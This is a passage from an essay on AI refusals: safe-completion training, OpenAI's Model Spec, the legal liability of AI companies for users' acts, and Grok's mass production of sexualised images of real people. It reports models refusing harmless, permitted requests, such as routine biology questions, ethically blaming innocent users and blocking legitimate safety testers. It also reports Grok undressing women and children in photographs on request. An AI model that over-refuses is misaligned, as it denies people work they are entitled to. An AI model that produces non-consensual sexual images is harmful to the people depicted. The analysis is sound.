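When a model wrongly refuses a request, its wording can also accuse the user. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models. Most of the models justified their refusals on ethical grounds, which blames the user, rather than citing their own rules or limits. The blame was mostly deserved in that test because the prompts were harmful, but the man who mentioned his drink had done nothing to deserve it, and he came away feeling that the model was no longer on his side.

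One user Tang and colleagues interviewed preferred the companion app Replika, which apologises and says it is still learning how to talk about the topic. That spares the user's feelings, but it may not be true. If a company has decided that its model should avoid a subject, the model won't learn to discuss it.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

In August 2025 OpenAI introduced safe-completions with GPT-5. This training method rewards a model for giving the most helpful answer it can within a safety policy. The older method, refusal training, taught a model to choose whether to comply or refuse.

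Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* how the older method could fail. They gave o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse, two versions of a question about igniting a material used in fireworks, both asking for the same technical details. The model fully answered the version that read like an engineering exercise, but refused to help at all with the one that opened by plainly asking how to light the material from a distance.

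They explain that refusal training made the answer depend on the intent the wording implied. In its reasoning, o3 treated the first version as a calculation and the second as a request for help with an explosive device. But neither version shows who is asking. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a plainer account of the method, points out that the user could be preparing a Fourth of July display, doing a school project or building explosives. A full answer might help a bomber, and a flat refusal is no use to someone running a firework display. Training o3 to treat the two versions alike would have removed the inconsistency, but o3 would still have had to give every user the same response, either a full answer or a refusal.

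GPT-5 took a middle course with the engineering version. It declined to give the figures, but referred the user to safety standards and the manufacturers' data and offered to draw up a list of questions for a supplier.

The first stage of the training follows deliberative alignment, but the examples now contain three kinds of response:

1. A direct answer, when the request is harmless.
2. A safe-completion, when the policy restricts the material but doesn't forbid it outright. The model gives general guidance and leaves out operational detail.
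3. A refusal with redirection, when the model can't safely help with any part of the request. It gives a short reason and suggests something else.

In the second stage the model writes answers, and two scoring models each give an answer a number between 0 and 1. The safety score, s, is 1 if the answer complies fully with the policy and 0 if it clearly or severely breaks it, with minor violations in between. The helpfulness score, h, is high if the answer does what the user asked, or if it helps indirectly with good alternatives and a well-explained refusal. The reward is the product of the two:

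r = h × s

Some invented scores for the fireworks question show what the model learns from this.

| Answer | h | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Useful guidance with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| General guidance and a list for the supplier | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

Averaging the two scores would give the full instructions 0.5 and the bare refusal 0.55, so a dangerous answer would do almost as well as a useless one. Multiplying them gives a severe violation zero, however helpful the answer is. The bare refusal still scores higher than the dangerous answer but lower than the general guidance, so the scoring rewards the model for finding something it can safely provide.

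OpenAI also rewrote its policy on wrongdoing. Under the old version, the model refused prompts that came too close to seeking advice or instructions for a crime. The test is now whether an answer would provide "meaningful facilitation", that is, make a harmful act materially easier to carry out. If a user asks how car thieves operate, the model can now give a broad overview of commonly known methods, but not a procedure to follow.

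### What the experiment found

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The models in the first pair, both similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, had the same architecture, amount of safety training and non-safety data, but one had refusal training and the other had safe-completion training. The second pair was the released models o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. These differ in many ways besides their safety training, so the first pair gives the cleaner test.

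The test used about 9,000 real ChatGPT prompts on safety-related subjects, roughly two thirds of them about illicit activity. Each model answered every prompt four times. Another model graded each answer as safe or unsafe, and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4. It also sorted the prompts into benign, dual-use and malicious, based only on their text. This sorting therefore also relied on apparent intent, and the researchers note that their classifier tended to label arguable prompts malicious.

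In the matched pair, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same elsewhere. The model trained this way did slightly worse on malicious prompts about illicit activity, though the researchers think the extra failures were mostly minor. Helpfulness rose a little for benign and dual-use prompts and by more than one point for malicious ones. The differences between the released models were larger. GPT-5 Thinking was 9 percentage points safer than o3 on dual-use prompts and 10 points safer on malicious ones.

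Unsafe answers also became less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the grader rated 42.7 per cent of o3's unsafe answers moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7 per cent of GPT-5 Thinking's. In the matched pair, safe-completion training raised helpfulness on these prompts by about half a point and left safety unchanged.

Human reviewers broadly agreed with the grader. They compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without access to OpenAI's policy, and three to five people judged each comparison.

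| Human review | Answers rated safe | Judged the more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pair, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Matched pair, safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts is less impressive than it looks, because a model can gain a full point on the 1 to 4 scale by refusing more informatively. A bare refusal scores 1, and an answer that gives the user only some education about safety scores 2. Such an answer has some value, but most people who asked for help with a crime will not feel that it helped them. The results for dual-use prompts matter more for innocent users. On those prompts, the matched pair shows a small but significant gain in helpfulness, along with better safety. OpenAI ran the study on its own models, but the main result is credible because reviewers who had never seen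 the company's policy agreed.

Safe-completions have not ended the refusal of harmless requests. GPT-5.5, which came after GPT-5 and was presumably trained in a similar way, refused more than half of the legitimate biology requests in *RefusalBench*. Partial help can also be hard to recognise as a refusal. One user in the mental health study preferred a flat refusal to a soft one for this reason. She called the soft kind "camouflaged" because the boilerplate sits inside paragraphs that appear to continue the conversation.

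### Content again, with an exception

A model that gives the firework enthusiast and the bomber the same general guidance doesn't need to work out which of them is asking. The restriction then depends largely on content again, this time the content of the answer, and it applies to everybody. A licensed pyrotechnician who asks GPT-5 the engineering question doesn't get the figures, just as Ripps couldn't open his photograph of a receipt and some cash, and so was better off with o3.

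With safe-completion, a model can leave out one dangerous step and keep the rest of an explanation, whereas the banknote detector can only allow a picture to open or refuse it. The standard of meaningful facilitation also depends on what people in general might do with an answer, though not on what this particular user will do with it.

Intent still matters when a user openly states a harmful aim, such as wanting to blow up a building. Under the same policy, the model courteously refuses to give that user even general information it would give anyone else. This restriction is based on intent, because only the stated purpose rules the information out. Apparent intent can also matter during training, since the scoring models receive the user's prompt as well as the answer.

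A user who admits bad intent may therefore be refused help that others would get, but an innocent explanation rarely gets a user the restricted details. This is unfair to honest professionals, but it makes sense because such explanations prove little. Someone who plans an explosion and doesn't say so will still get the general guidance, which by design should be of little use to them.

The method suits written answers better than pictures. Technical advice can be more or less detailed, so a model can usually give a version that is both useful and safe. An obvious cartoon might be a safe-completion for the picture of Hale. But if an edit partly repaired a bedroom wall well enough to satisfy an honest decorator, it would also be useful to the landlord in court. When all the harm comes from how a picture is later used, a tool has to rely on the user's stated purpose or leave the matter to the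 court.

### Questions, credentials and weaker models

When a user's purpose is unclear, a tool can ask about it. People in both groups that Tang and colleagues interviewed wanted this. One user suggested that the model state its interpretation of his message and ask whether it is correct. A professional explained that clinicians assess a patient who may be suicidal by asking about a plan, the intention to carry it out and access to the means, and that they become more concerned as the answers indicate greater risk. A model could respond in similar steps instead of treating every mention of death as an emergency.

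Asking questions is a good way to correct a misreading when the user, like the man with the drink, has good reason to explain himself. Questions work less well against deception, because a fraudster, unlike most patients who come to a clinician for help, wants to be misunderstood. Questions also make users disclose more. The man felt watched after the refusal and was unsure what would happen to what he had already said, so he might not have welcomed several more questions about his health.

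Another option is to pass doubtful cases to a person. Gondil tested whether models could predict their own refusals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its highest level of confidence to about 85 per cent of its predictions, and 98.3 per cent of those were right. Gondil proposes sending the rest to human reviewers. This wouldn't work for every model, since GPT-5.2 gave its highest confidence to 80 per cent of its wrong predictions. And a model that correctly predicts its refusal may still be wrong to refuse. A reviewer might notice that a "die" is a machine tool, but could judge no better than the model whether the person asking about Hale was telling the truth, and would have to read a private conversation to try.

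Verified access depends on who the user is rather than what the user intends. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. The general public got Claude Fable 5, with safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. A small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers got Claude Mythos 5, which lacks the hacking safeguards. Anthropic also planned to give selected biologists a version without the restrictions on biology and chemistry. New York's law on 3D printers takes the same approach by letting licensed gunsmiths buy an unrestricted machine.

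Credentials help because harmful requests are rarer among verified professionals. If only one in 100,000 of their requests were harmful, only about one flag in 2,100 from the same illustrative check would be right, and the check would block a great deal of legitimate work for each harmful request it stopped. But a credential doesn't show what someone will do next, and a dishonest insider would have the more powerful tool. Verification also favours people with institutions behind them. A bank's security team can prove what it does, but a satirist or a student teaching herself security has no credential to show.

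For everybody else, Anthropic reduced the harm from mistaken flags. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5 about hacking, biology or chemistry, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers it instead. It also answers requests that look like attempts to copy Fable 5's abilities by collecting its answers. Flagged users get a somewhat worse reply rather than none, and they aren't accused of anything. The 1,998 innocent people in the illustrative table would then have only a minor grievance, which makes a cautious check easier to justify.

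Anthropic says it made the safeguards strict so that it could release the model quickly, and admits they sometimes catch harmless requests. The safeguards take effect in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. That figure includes correct flags, and as an average it is a poor guide to the effect on any one profession, because Fable 5 at first passed on most requests about biology and chemistry. Silicon Canals reported that these included routine questions about mitochondria, mRNA vaccines and cancer. A rule this broad sorts requests by subject and hardly takes into account why a person is asking.

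The switch can also leave users unsure which model is answering them. Anthropic promised to tell them whenever it happened, but according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, even professional testers couldn't readily tell which model they had. Several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. To find out whether a model is dangerous, testers have to send it dangerous-looking requests, so their apparent intent is almost always bad.

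### The Model Spec of October 2026

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) required the model to obey users and developers except in specific categories that called for refusal or a safe-completion. The version of 29 October 2026 puts more weight on understanding what people are trying to do. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models have to understand human intentions and values, not just interpret instructions. The first of the five values it names is faithfulness to human intent.

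"Intent" in that phrase mainly means the goal the model should help with. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection, "consider context carefully", covers how conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's view of what people want. A model that follows it will draw on more than the wording of a single request, both when it helps and when it declines.

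The new Spec also warns against taking inference too far. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, AI newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a passage saying that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its own judgement for the user's and risks paternalism. Mowshowitz reports that the model should ask for clarification when needed, or offer safer alternatives. The firmest prohibitions are unchanged, and Mowshowitz considers the new document similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

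The warning applies most naturally when the user's own interests are at stake, as when someone is about to send an angry email. The model may suggest waiting, but the decision belongs to the user. The warning's implications are less clear when a third party would be harmed. If the model suspects that a picture of Hale is meant for his employer, it can't defer to the user on the ground that the decision is the user's own. The prohibitions may settle such a case by the picture's content, as OpenAI's image rules probably do. Otherwise the model has to judge what the user really wants. Asking openly is at least better than deciding privately, because an innocent user can then correct the mistake.

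Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and teach little about hard cases. This is a serious gap, since apparent and real intent are most likely to differ in ambiguous requests. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Until they do, greater use of memory carries a risk as well as a benefit. Remembering a horror writer's profession may stop a model from misreading the scripts, but a model that once took a joke about a neighbour seriously could repeat that mistake in the next conversation.

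## The toolmaker's legal responsibility for what users do

When a landlord tells an assistant that a photograph has to fool a judge, the company running the assistant has information that the maker of an ordinary image editor never receives. Whether the company has a legal duty to act on that information depends on the kind of legal claim. In US copyright law, a supplier isn't liable merely because it knows what its customers will do. In a negligence case, the outcome may depend on what the company could foresee. If the company made the picture itself, it may be liable for its own act, regardless of what it knew about the user.

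### From the video recorder to the internet provider

*Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) is the latest in a line of U.S. Supreme Court decisions that began with *Sony v. Universal* (1984). In the 1984 case, copyright owners sued the maker and retailers of the Betamax video recorder. Viewers could use it to record a television programme and watch it later, which the Court considered lawful, or to copy programmes for sale, which infringed copyright. A lower court had held Sony liable, partly because it thought infringement was the machine's main or most conspicuous use. The Supreme Court reversed because the Betamax was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses", a test based on what a machine can do rather than what most buyers do with it.

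In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), two companies distributed file-sharing software that had lawful uses, but they promoted it as a tool for infringement and advertised it to people who had used earlier infringing services. The Supreme Court held that a jury could find the companies liable for inducing their users to infringe. The companies had also declined to filter out infringing files, but the Court noted in a footnote that failing to prevent infringement would not by itself make them liable.

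Cox provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a firm working for Sony and other music companies sent it 163,148 notices identifying connections that people had used to share music illegally. Cox sent warnings and suspended accounts, and said this ended 98 per cent of the infringement identified. But it permanently cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, while it cut off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

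On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court overturned the ruling against Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of the nine justices, held that a provider is liable for contributing to a user's infringement only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to infringement, meaning one with no other substantial use. Knowing that users infringe isn't enough, and Thomas cited a 1911 decision in which the Court had said that a seller's "mere indifferent supposition or knowledge" about a buyer's plans does not create liability.

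The law professor Tyler Ochoa notes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the majority seemingly rejected a standard that made knowledge plus a material contribution enough for liability. *Getting Online Copyright Right* (Cotropia and Gibson, 2026) calls the Court's new direction "a welcome corrective".

Liability under this rule depends on the provider's intent. Suppose a market trader tells an image generator that he wants a famous cartoon character to print on T-shirts and that he has no licence. This is good evidence of the trader's intent, but it doesn't show that the company wanted him to infringe. So even a user's open admission creates no duty to refuse under this branch of copyright law.

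Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to limiting liability to inducement and tailored services. She argued that the earlier cases left room for other rules, such as aiding and abetting, which requires an intention to help a wrong succeed. A court may infer that intention if the helper knew that the wrong was substantially certain to follow. Her example is somebody who hands over a gun knowing that the recipient will shoot a person with it. Cox didn't know enough for such an inference, because the notices identified a connection but not the person using it, who could have been anyone in the household or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password.

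An AI service often has the information that Cox lacked. Sotomayor objected that the majority's rule would protect a provider even if it sold a connection to a customer who told it that his previous provider had cut him off for years of piracy. The T-shirt seller is much like that customer. The majority's rule shields the image generator's owner from contributory liability, but Sotomayor's might not, although even a stated plan doesn't make infringement certain.

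Sotomayor discusses two recent aiding-and-abetting cases outside copyright, both of which the Court rejected. One was against social media companies over a terrorist attack by ISIS, and the other was brought by Mexico against gun manufacturers. The Court had little doubt that the manufacturers knew some dealers sold guns unlawfully, but Mexico did not identify any specific criminal transactions. By contrast, if a user explains in a chat that a fake picture of Martin Hale's arrest has to convince his employer, the stored conversation shows the account, the victim and the plan.

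### When the company makes the picture

Thomas noted that internet providers have limited knowledge of how people use their services and can't directly control that use. An AI company may have much more knowledge and control, depending on where the model runs.

| | What the company can see | Where the new copy is made | What the company can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betamax recorder | Nothing | The customer's home | Nothing after the sale |
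| Cox's internet service | Notices about a connection | Subscribers' computers | The whole connection |
| Hosted image generator | The request and the picture | The company's computers | A single picture |
| Open-weight image generator | Nothing | The user's computer | Nothing after release |

The Betamax is therefore a good analogy for an open-weight model and a poor one for a hosted service. Cox was about liability for somebody else's infringement, but a person who makes an infringing copy is directly liable, and the copyright owner doesn't have to prove intent.

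Who makes a copy is less clear when a user orders it and a company's machine produces it. In 2008 the federal appeals court in New York held that a cable company's customers made the copies when they recorded programmes on equipment at the company's premises. The court distinguished commanding a machine that responds automatically from asking an employee, who decides to operate the copier. An image generator runs automatically, but it also interprets the request and can decline it, so it fits neither description well.

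AI companies may find it hard to argue that the user made the picture, because the US Copyright Office has found that prompts usually convey only ideas. That finding was about who owns a picture rather than who infringes by making it, but a copyright owner would certainly quote it.

If the company is directly liable, the user's purpose could still matter through fair use, the American rule that permits some copying for purposes such as criticism and teaching. But a company can't always rely on its customer's purpose. In 1996 another appeals court ruled against a commercial copy shop that sold packs of book excerpts to students, and didn't let the shop rely on the students' educational aims. Similarly, a satirist's good reason for copying a cartoon character may not protect a company that draws the character for paying subscribers. Direct liability therefore gives companies a reason to adopt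 a content-based restriction that blocks famous characters for everybody.

Cox also left open vicarious liability, which applies to a company that profits directly from an infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer. The appeals court rejected this claim because Cox had not profited directly, and the Supreme Court declined to review that part. A service that can refuse individual pictures can supervise its users far more closely than Cox could, but a copyright owner would still have to show that the company profited directly, which may be difficult if users pay a flat monthly fee.

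### Neutral tools under Section 230

Internet companies in the United States usually rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 to defend against claims such as defamation and many kinds of fraud. Under this law, a company isn't treated as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. The protection doesn't cover intellectual property claims or material that the company helped to create or develop.

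The best-known account of what counts as helping comes from a 2008 decision about Roommates.com, a website that matched people looking for shared housing. The site used menus to ask new users their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and what they preferred in a flatmate on each point. Fair-housing groups sued over discrimination. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Section 230 did not cover the menus, because the site had written the questions and the possible answers and required users to answer in order to use the service.

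The site also had a blank box for additional comments, where some users typed discriminatory demands of their own. The court held that Section 230 did cover the box, because the site had not asked for such demands or shaped them. It compared this with an ordinary search engine, a neutral tool that people can use for unlawful searches without any contribution from its owner to what makes them unlawful. (In 2012 the same court decided that fair-housing law did not apply to choosing a flatmate, so the menus had been lawful all along.)

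A tool is neutral here if the company providing it does not materially contribute to what makes the material unlawful. It can be neutral without being purpose-blind. The staff of Roommates.com could have read every comment and learned exactly what each user wanted, and the comment box would still have been a neutral tool.

A chatbot's prompt field resembles the blank box, but the company's software writes or draws a reply. Two rulings by Judge Richard Seeborg on 24 March 2026, the day before the Cox decision, show why this difference matters. Both concerned advertisements on Meta's platforms that lured people into buying Chinese penny stocks at inflated prices.

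In *Suddeth v. Meta*, investment advisers and other financial professionals sued Meta over advertisements that falsely showed them endorsing stocks. They argued that Meta's algorithms had spread the fraud. Judge Seeborg of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the complaint because Meta's tools for distributing advertisements were neutral about content and the scammers alone had chosen to lie (*Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Class Action Complaint with Leave to Amend*, 2026).

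In *Bouck v. Meta*, people who had bought the stocks alleged instead that an AI tool called Advantage+ Creative had generated some of the text and images in the advertisements. Meta replied that its tools were neutral and that the scammers had supplied everything unlawful, according to *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026). Seeborg disagreed. He accepted that the tool would not have produced the language without the scammers' prompts, "but that language is still the creation of Meta," as quoted in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) on Eric Goldman's blog.

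Seeborg was deciding an early motion, so he had to assume the allegations were true. In June he dismissed the case because federal securities law barred state-law claims of this kind. As a result, no court established what Meta's tool had written.

An example in the Roommates.com decision also applies closely to image editing. A website that deletes "not" from a user's statement that somebody did not steal a painting has created the libel itself and loses its immunity. An assistant that removes the crack from the landlord's photograph likewise turns a true picture into a false one. The landlord asks for the change, whereas the website makes it without being asked, but after Bouck that difference may not be enough to protect the company.

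### Who is the author of an AI's answer?

Former congressman Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, thinks it doesn't cover generated output. Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* quotes him as saying that when ChatGPT creates illegal content, "Section 230 will not be a defense". Jess Miers, a law professor at the University of Akron, reaches the same conclusion because developers control their chatbots tightly and the output expresses the developers' editorial choices. Ryan Calo of the University of Washington told the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, that OpenAI is the publisher of what ChatGPT writes.

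One argument for protecting developers is that they can't predict every answer a chatbot gives, so the chatbot might count as a separate speaker and its developer might be protected like a website that hosts a stranger's post. The law professor Eugene Volokh objects that this would leave someone libeled by a chatbot with nobody to sue. His objection seems decisive, since Section 230 moves responsibility to another speaker and a chatbot can't pay damages.

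A better argument is that the user sometimes supplies everything that makes the output unlawful. If someone writes a lie about Hale and asks a chatbot to correct the spelling, the company has contributed nothing to the libel. EFF's *Generative AI and Section 230* accepts this and would also protect an AI tool that only gathers existing information, as a search engine does. In EFF's view, the company loses protection if its tool fabricates the harmful part, and courts will have to work out the many cases in between. The fake picture of Hale's arrest is one of those cases, because the neighbour who ordered it supplied the false idea and a snapshot of Hale, which the tool turned into a convincing image.

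The law firm Crowell & Moring notes that courts have not all ruled the same way. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), a federal court in California found that a website kept its immunity when it used generative AI to moderate users' posts. The ruling is weak support for protecting a chatbot's answers, because moderation deals with other people's words, but it does suggest that a website wouldn't lose protection simply for using AI to judge a user's material.

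Fortune (2025) reported in October that no court had ruled on whether Section 230 covers AI-generated content. Since then the trend has been against the companies, at least early in a case, according to Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026). No appeals court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's answers.

Even a company that Section 230 protects may now have to wait longer to benefit from it. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that the law provides a defence against liability, not immunity from being sued. Techdirt's *section 230* archive includes a strong criticism of this ruling, on the ground that the law's main value lay in ending bad cases early.

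### Negligence and defective products

Many recent suits treat the AI system as a faulty product. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes the case brought by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT. They argue that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. Such a claim doesn't require proof that the company intended harm, so the Cox decision does little to help the defence.

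A maker can use a user's behaviour in its own defence, as OpenAI did in the Raine case. *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites 'misuse' of ChatGPT* (Lawler, 2025) reports that the company blamed "misuse" and "unforeseeable use", among other things. OpenAI also cited terms that forbid users to bypass its protective measures, and invoked Section 230. The foreseeability argument is weaker for a chatbot than for a hammer, because a user may have described the supposedly unforeseeable use in the conversation.

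Foreseeability is also in dispute in the suits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports the claim by one victim's widow that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. If the case goes to trial, his ChatGPT transcripts will be important evidence of how much of his purpose was apparent.

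American courts don't usually require a business to protect a stranger from a customer unless it has a special relationship with one of them. But that rule applies only to businesses that fail to step in. In Bouck, Seeborg let the negligence claim proceed without a special relationship because the plaintiffs alleged that Meta had done more than "sit idle". By the same reasoning, a company whose software draws Hale in handcuffs has taken part, so a court could ask whether it took reasonable care.

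These are still mostly arguments. In April 2026 Seeborg also refused to make a suit over ChatGPT's alleged role in two deaths wait for proceedings in state courts (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). In July another court ordered Google to defend against a claim about false statements by its AI (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). Neither ruling held OpenAI or Google liable.

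### A British law on supplying tools for hacking

In British law, it is a crime to supply an article, including a computer program, while believing that someone is likely to use it for hacking, even if the supplier doesn't want this to happen. This offence is in section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which Parliament added in 2006. The section also makes it a crime to make or supply an article intending that someone will use it for hacking.

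Security staff and people who break into email accounts use many of the same programs. Someone who publishes a password-testing program for anyone to download may have no particular belief about what the next person will do with it. If a customer first writes that he wants to get into his ex-wife's email, the supplier can hardly avoid believing that he will use the program for that. Supplying the program may be lawful in the first case and criminal in the second because of what the customer disclosed. Under the rule in Cox, however, the customer's message would not create contributory liability.

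An AI service that writes such a program on request receives messages like this one, but perhaps no human reads them. A prosecutor would probably have to show that a person at the company held the belief, and a classifier's score isn't obviously anybody's belief. Lawmakers can avoid this difficulty by targeting a type of tool directly. Minnesota has done this with apps that make fake nude pictures, and xAI has challenged the law in court, according to Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026).

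### Is it safer to check or not to check?

In 1991 a US court found that CompuServe, an early online service, was not liable for a libel in a publication it carried, because it had no reason to know of it. In 1995 another court treated Prodigy, a similar service, as a publisher, partly because it used software to screen its message boards for offensive language. Companies that screened their users' posts were therefore more exposed to liability than those that didn't. Congress passed Section 230 the following year, in part to remove this penalty. If Section 230 doesn't cover generated output, AI companies may face the same penalty for screening.

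So far, checking has mostly helped defendants. In Cox, the Supreme Court counted the company's warnings and suspensions as evidence that it had not encouraged infringement. In 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a case about false statements by ChatGPT. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court treated OpenAI's extensive efforts to reduce such errors as evidence that the company had not been negligent. Miers also thinks it is hard to justify holding a company liable when a user deliberately got round its reasonable safeguards.

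Checks can also produce damaging evidence. If a classifier flags a request and the service fulfils it anyway, a plaintiff will argue that the company knew. In the previous section's illustrative example, however, only about one flag in 22 was right, which is far short of the substantial certainty that Sotomayor's version of aiding and abetting requires. Such a flag could still matter in a negligence case, because a one-in-22 chance of serious harm may lead a reasonable company to look more closely.

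A company that boasts about its safeguards takes a further risk. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly for allegedly making unfounded claims of safety. Among other things, they allege that some of its guardrails are easy to get round. This is more a reason to describe safeguards accurately than to abandon them. In Bouck, Meta escaped a breach-of-contract claim because its terms expressed only an aspiration to fight fraud and promised no particular steps.

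Seeborg's ruling suggests that a hosted service may not be able to avoid responsibility by choosing to have software, rather than people, review what users post. Meta told him that only software had reviewed the fraudulent advertisements. He called this "confounding" and refused to let Meta plead ignorance "because it tasked some software program with doing the first pass". Eric Goldman's blog criticises him for passing too quickly over the questions of when a machine "knows" something and whether handing the screening to software amounts to wilful blindness. The criticism is fair, because a company that scans a billion messages doesn't know their contents in the way that a print shop's owner knows what is on a leaflet.

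Copyright law now gives internet providers less incentive to check what users do. A provider can qualify for a defence known as a safe harbour if it has a policy of cutting off repeat infringers in appropriate cases. Sotomayor argued that the majority had made this defence pointless, since a provider that does nothing is now equally safe. Thomas replied that the safe harbour only adds a defence and was never meant to create liability. Cox's own lawyer conceded that the provision would no longer do anything.

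For most other legal claims, a hosted AI service is probably safer if it checks requests, since it receives them all and would struggle to explain why it looked at none. The maker of an open-weight model doesn't see the requests, so it can more plausibly claim ignorance, although plaintiffs could still argue that it released a defective product.

The law also gives a company that does check requests a reason to refuse too many of them. Someone harmed by an AI's answer may sue for millions, while a user who is wrongly refused has little to claim. When Adobe's assistant refused to discuss a lawyer's criminal brief, the lawyer planned to ask only for a refund.

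## The argument from preventing harm

The most common moral defence of an AI company's refusal is that it prevents harm. Fear of a lawsuit can also explain why a company refuses a request, but it doesn't show that the refusal is right.

1. The tool makes a serious harm much easier to commit.
2. Its maker can recognise the harmful use.
3. Refusing that use reduces the total harm and does not merely move it elsewhere.
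4. The cost to innocent users is proportionate to the harm prevented.
5. So the maker may, or must, refuse.

A company may refuse a request if refusing isn't wrong, but it must refuse only if helping would be wrong, which is harder to show. A print shop may turn away a hateful leaflet even if the shop next door will print it, provided it treats its other customers fairly. But if refusing would change nothing, it's difficult to see how preventing harm could require it, although a company might still have to refuse to avoid complicity.

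Sexual images of real people made without their consent are a good test of the argument, because few people doubt that they cause serious harm. In the winter of 2025–26, one AI tool produced such images on an enormous scale.

### What happened with Grok

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has its own website and app. It also has a public account on the social network X, where any user can address it in a reply to someone else's post. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) describes how Grok's image features developed. The public account began making pictures in March 2025 and editing existing ones about a month later. In July, xAI gave Grok a model that was better at keeping a person's face recognisable. On 23 and 24 December, an "Edit Image" button appeared on pictures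 across X, including those other people had posted.

On 31 December, Elon Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from then until 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. Many users asked Grok to undress women and children in photographs, and it posted the results publicly.

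Several groups estimated how many of the images were sexual. The earliest large sample is in Bouchaud's (2026) *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the French non-profit AI Forensics. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, produced the highest estimate, which The Decoder details in *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

| Source | Images examined | Method | Finding |
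|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000, from 25 December to 1 January | A Google model described each image, with a manual check of 100 | 53% showed people in minimal attire |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | One model found women and another found sexual content, with a manual check of a selection | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
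| CCDH | A random 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January | AI-assisted analysis | 65% were sexualised, or about 3 million of 4.6 million |

Much of the gap between the last two figures comes from definitions. The New York Times counted only images of women, while CCDH also counted men and children and treated any swimwear as sexual. CCDH's figure for children is less certain than the others because it rests on 101 images in the sample. Scaling up from those images gives an estimate of about 23,000, but chance alone could put the true figure between roughly 19,000 and 28,000, before allowing for classification mistakes. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, describes 23,000 as a minimum, which the method doesn't support.

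X and xAI told the Canadian commissioner that they began investigating on 28 December. On 8 January, they limited image generation by the public account to paying subscribers and stopped it from answering prompts for sexualised images of identifiable people. They said they extended the second measure to the rest of Grok on 14 January. According to DW, X also announced that it would block users from making pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear where such pictures are illegal.

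AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the public account's output changed quickly, with fewer than 10 per cent of sampled images showing people in minimal attire by 13 and 14 January, down from about half. But users could still generate much more explicit images on Grok's own website and app.

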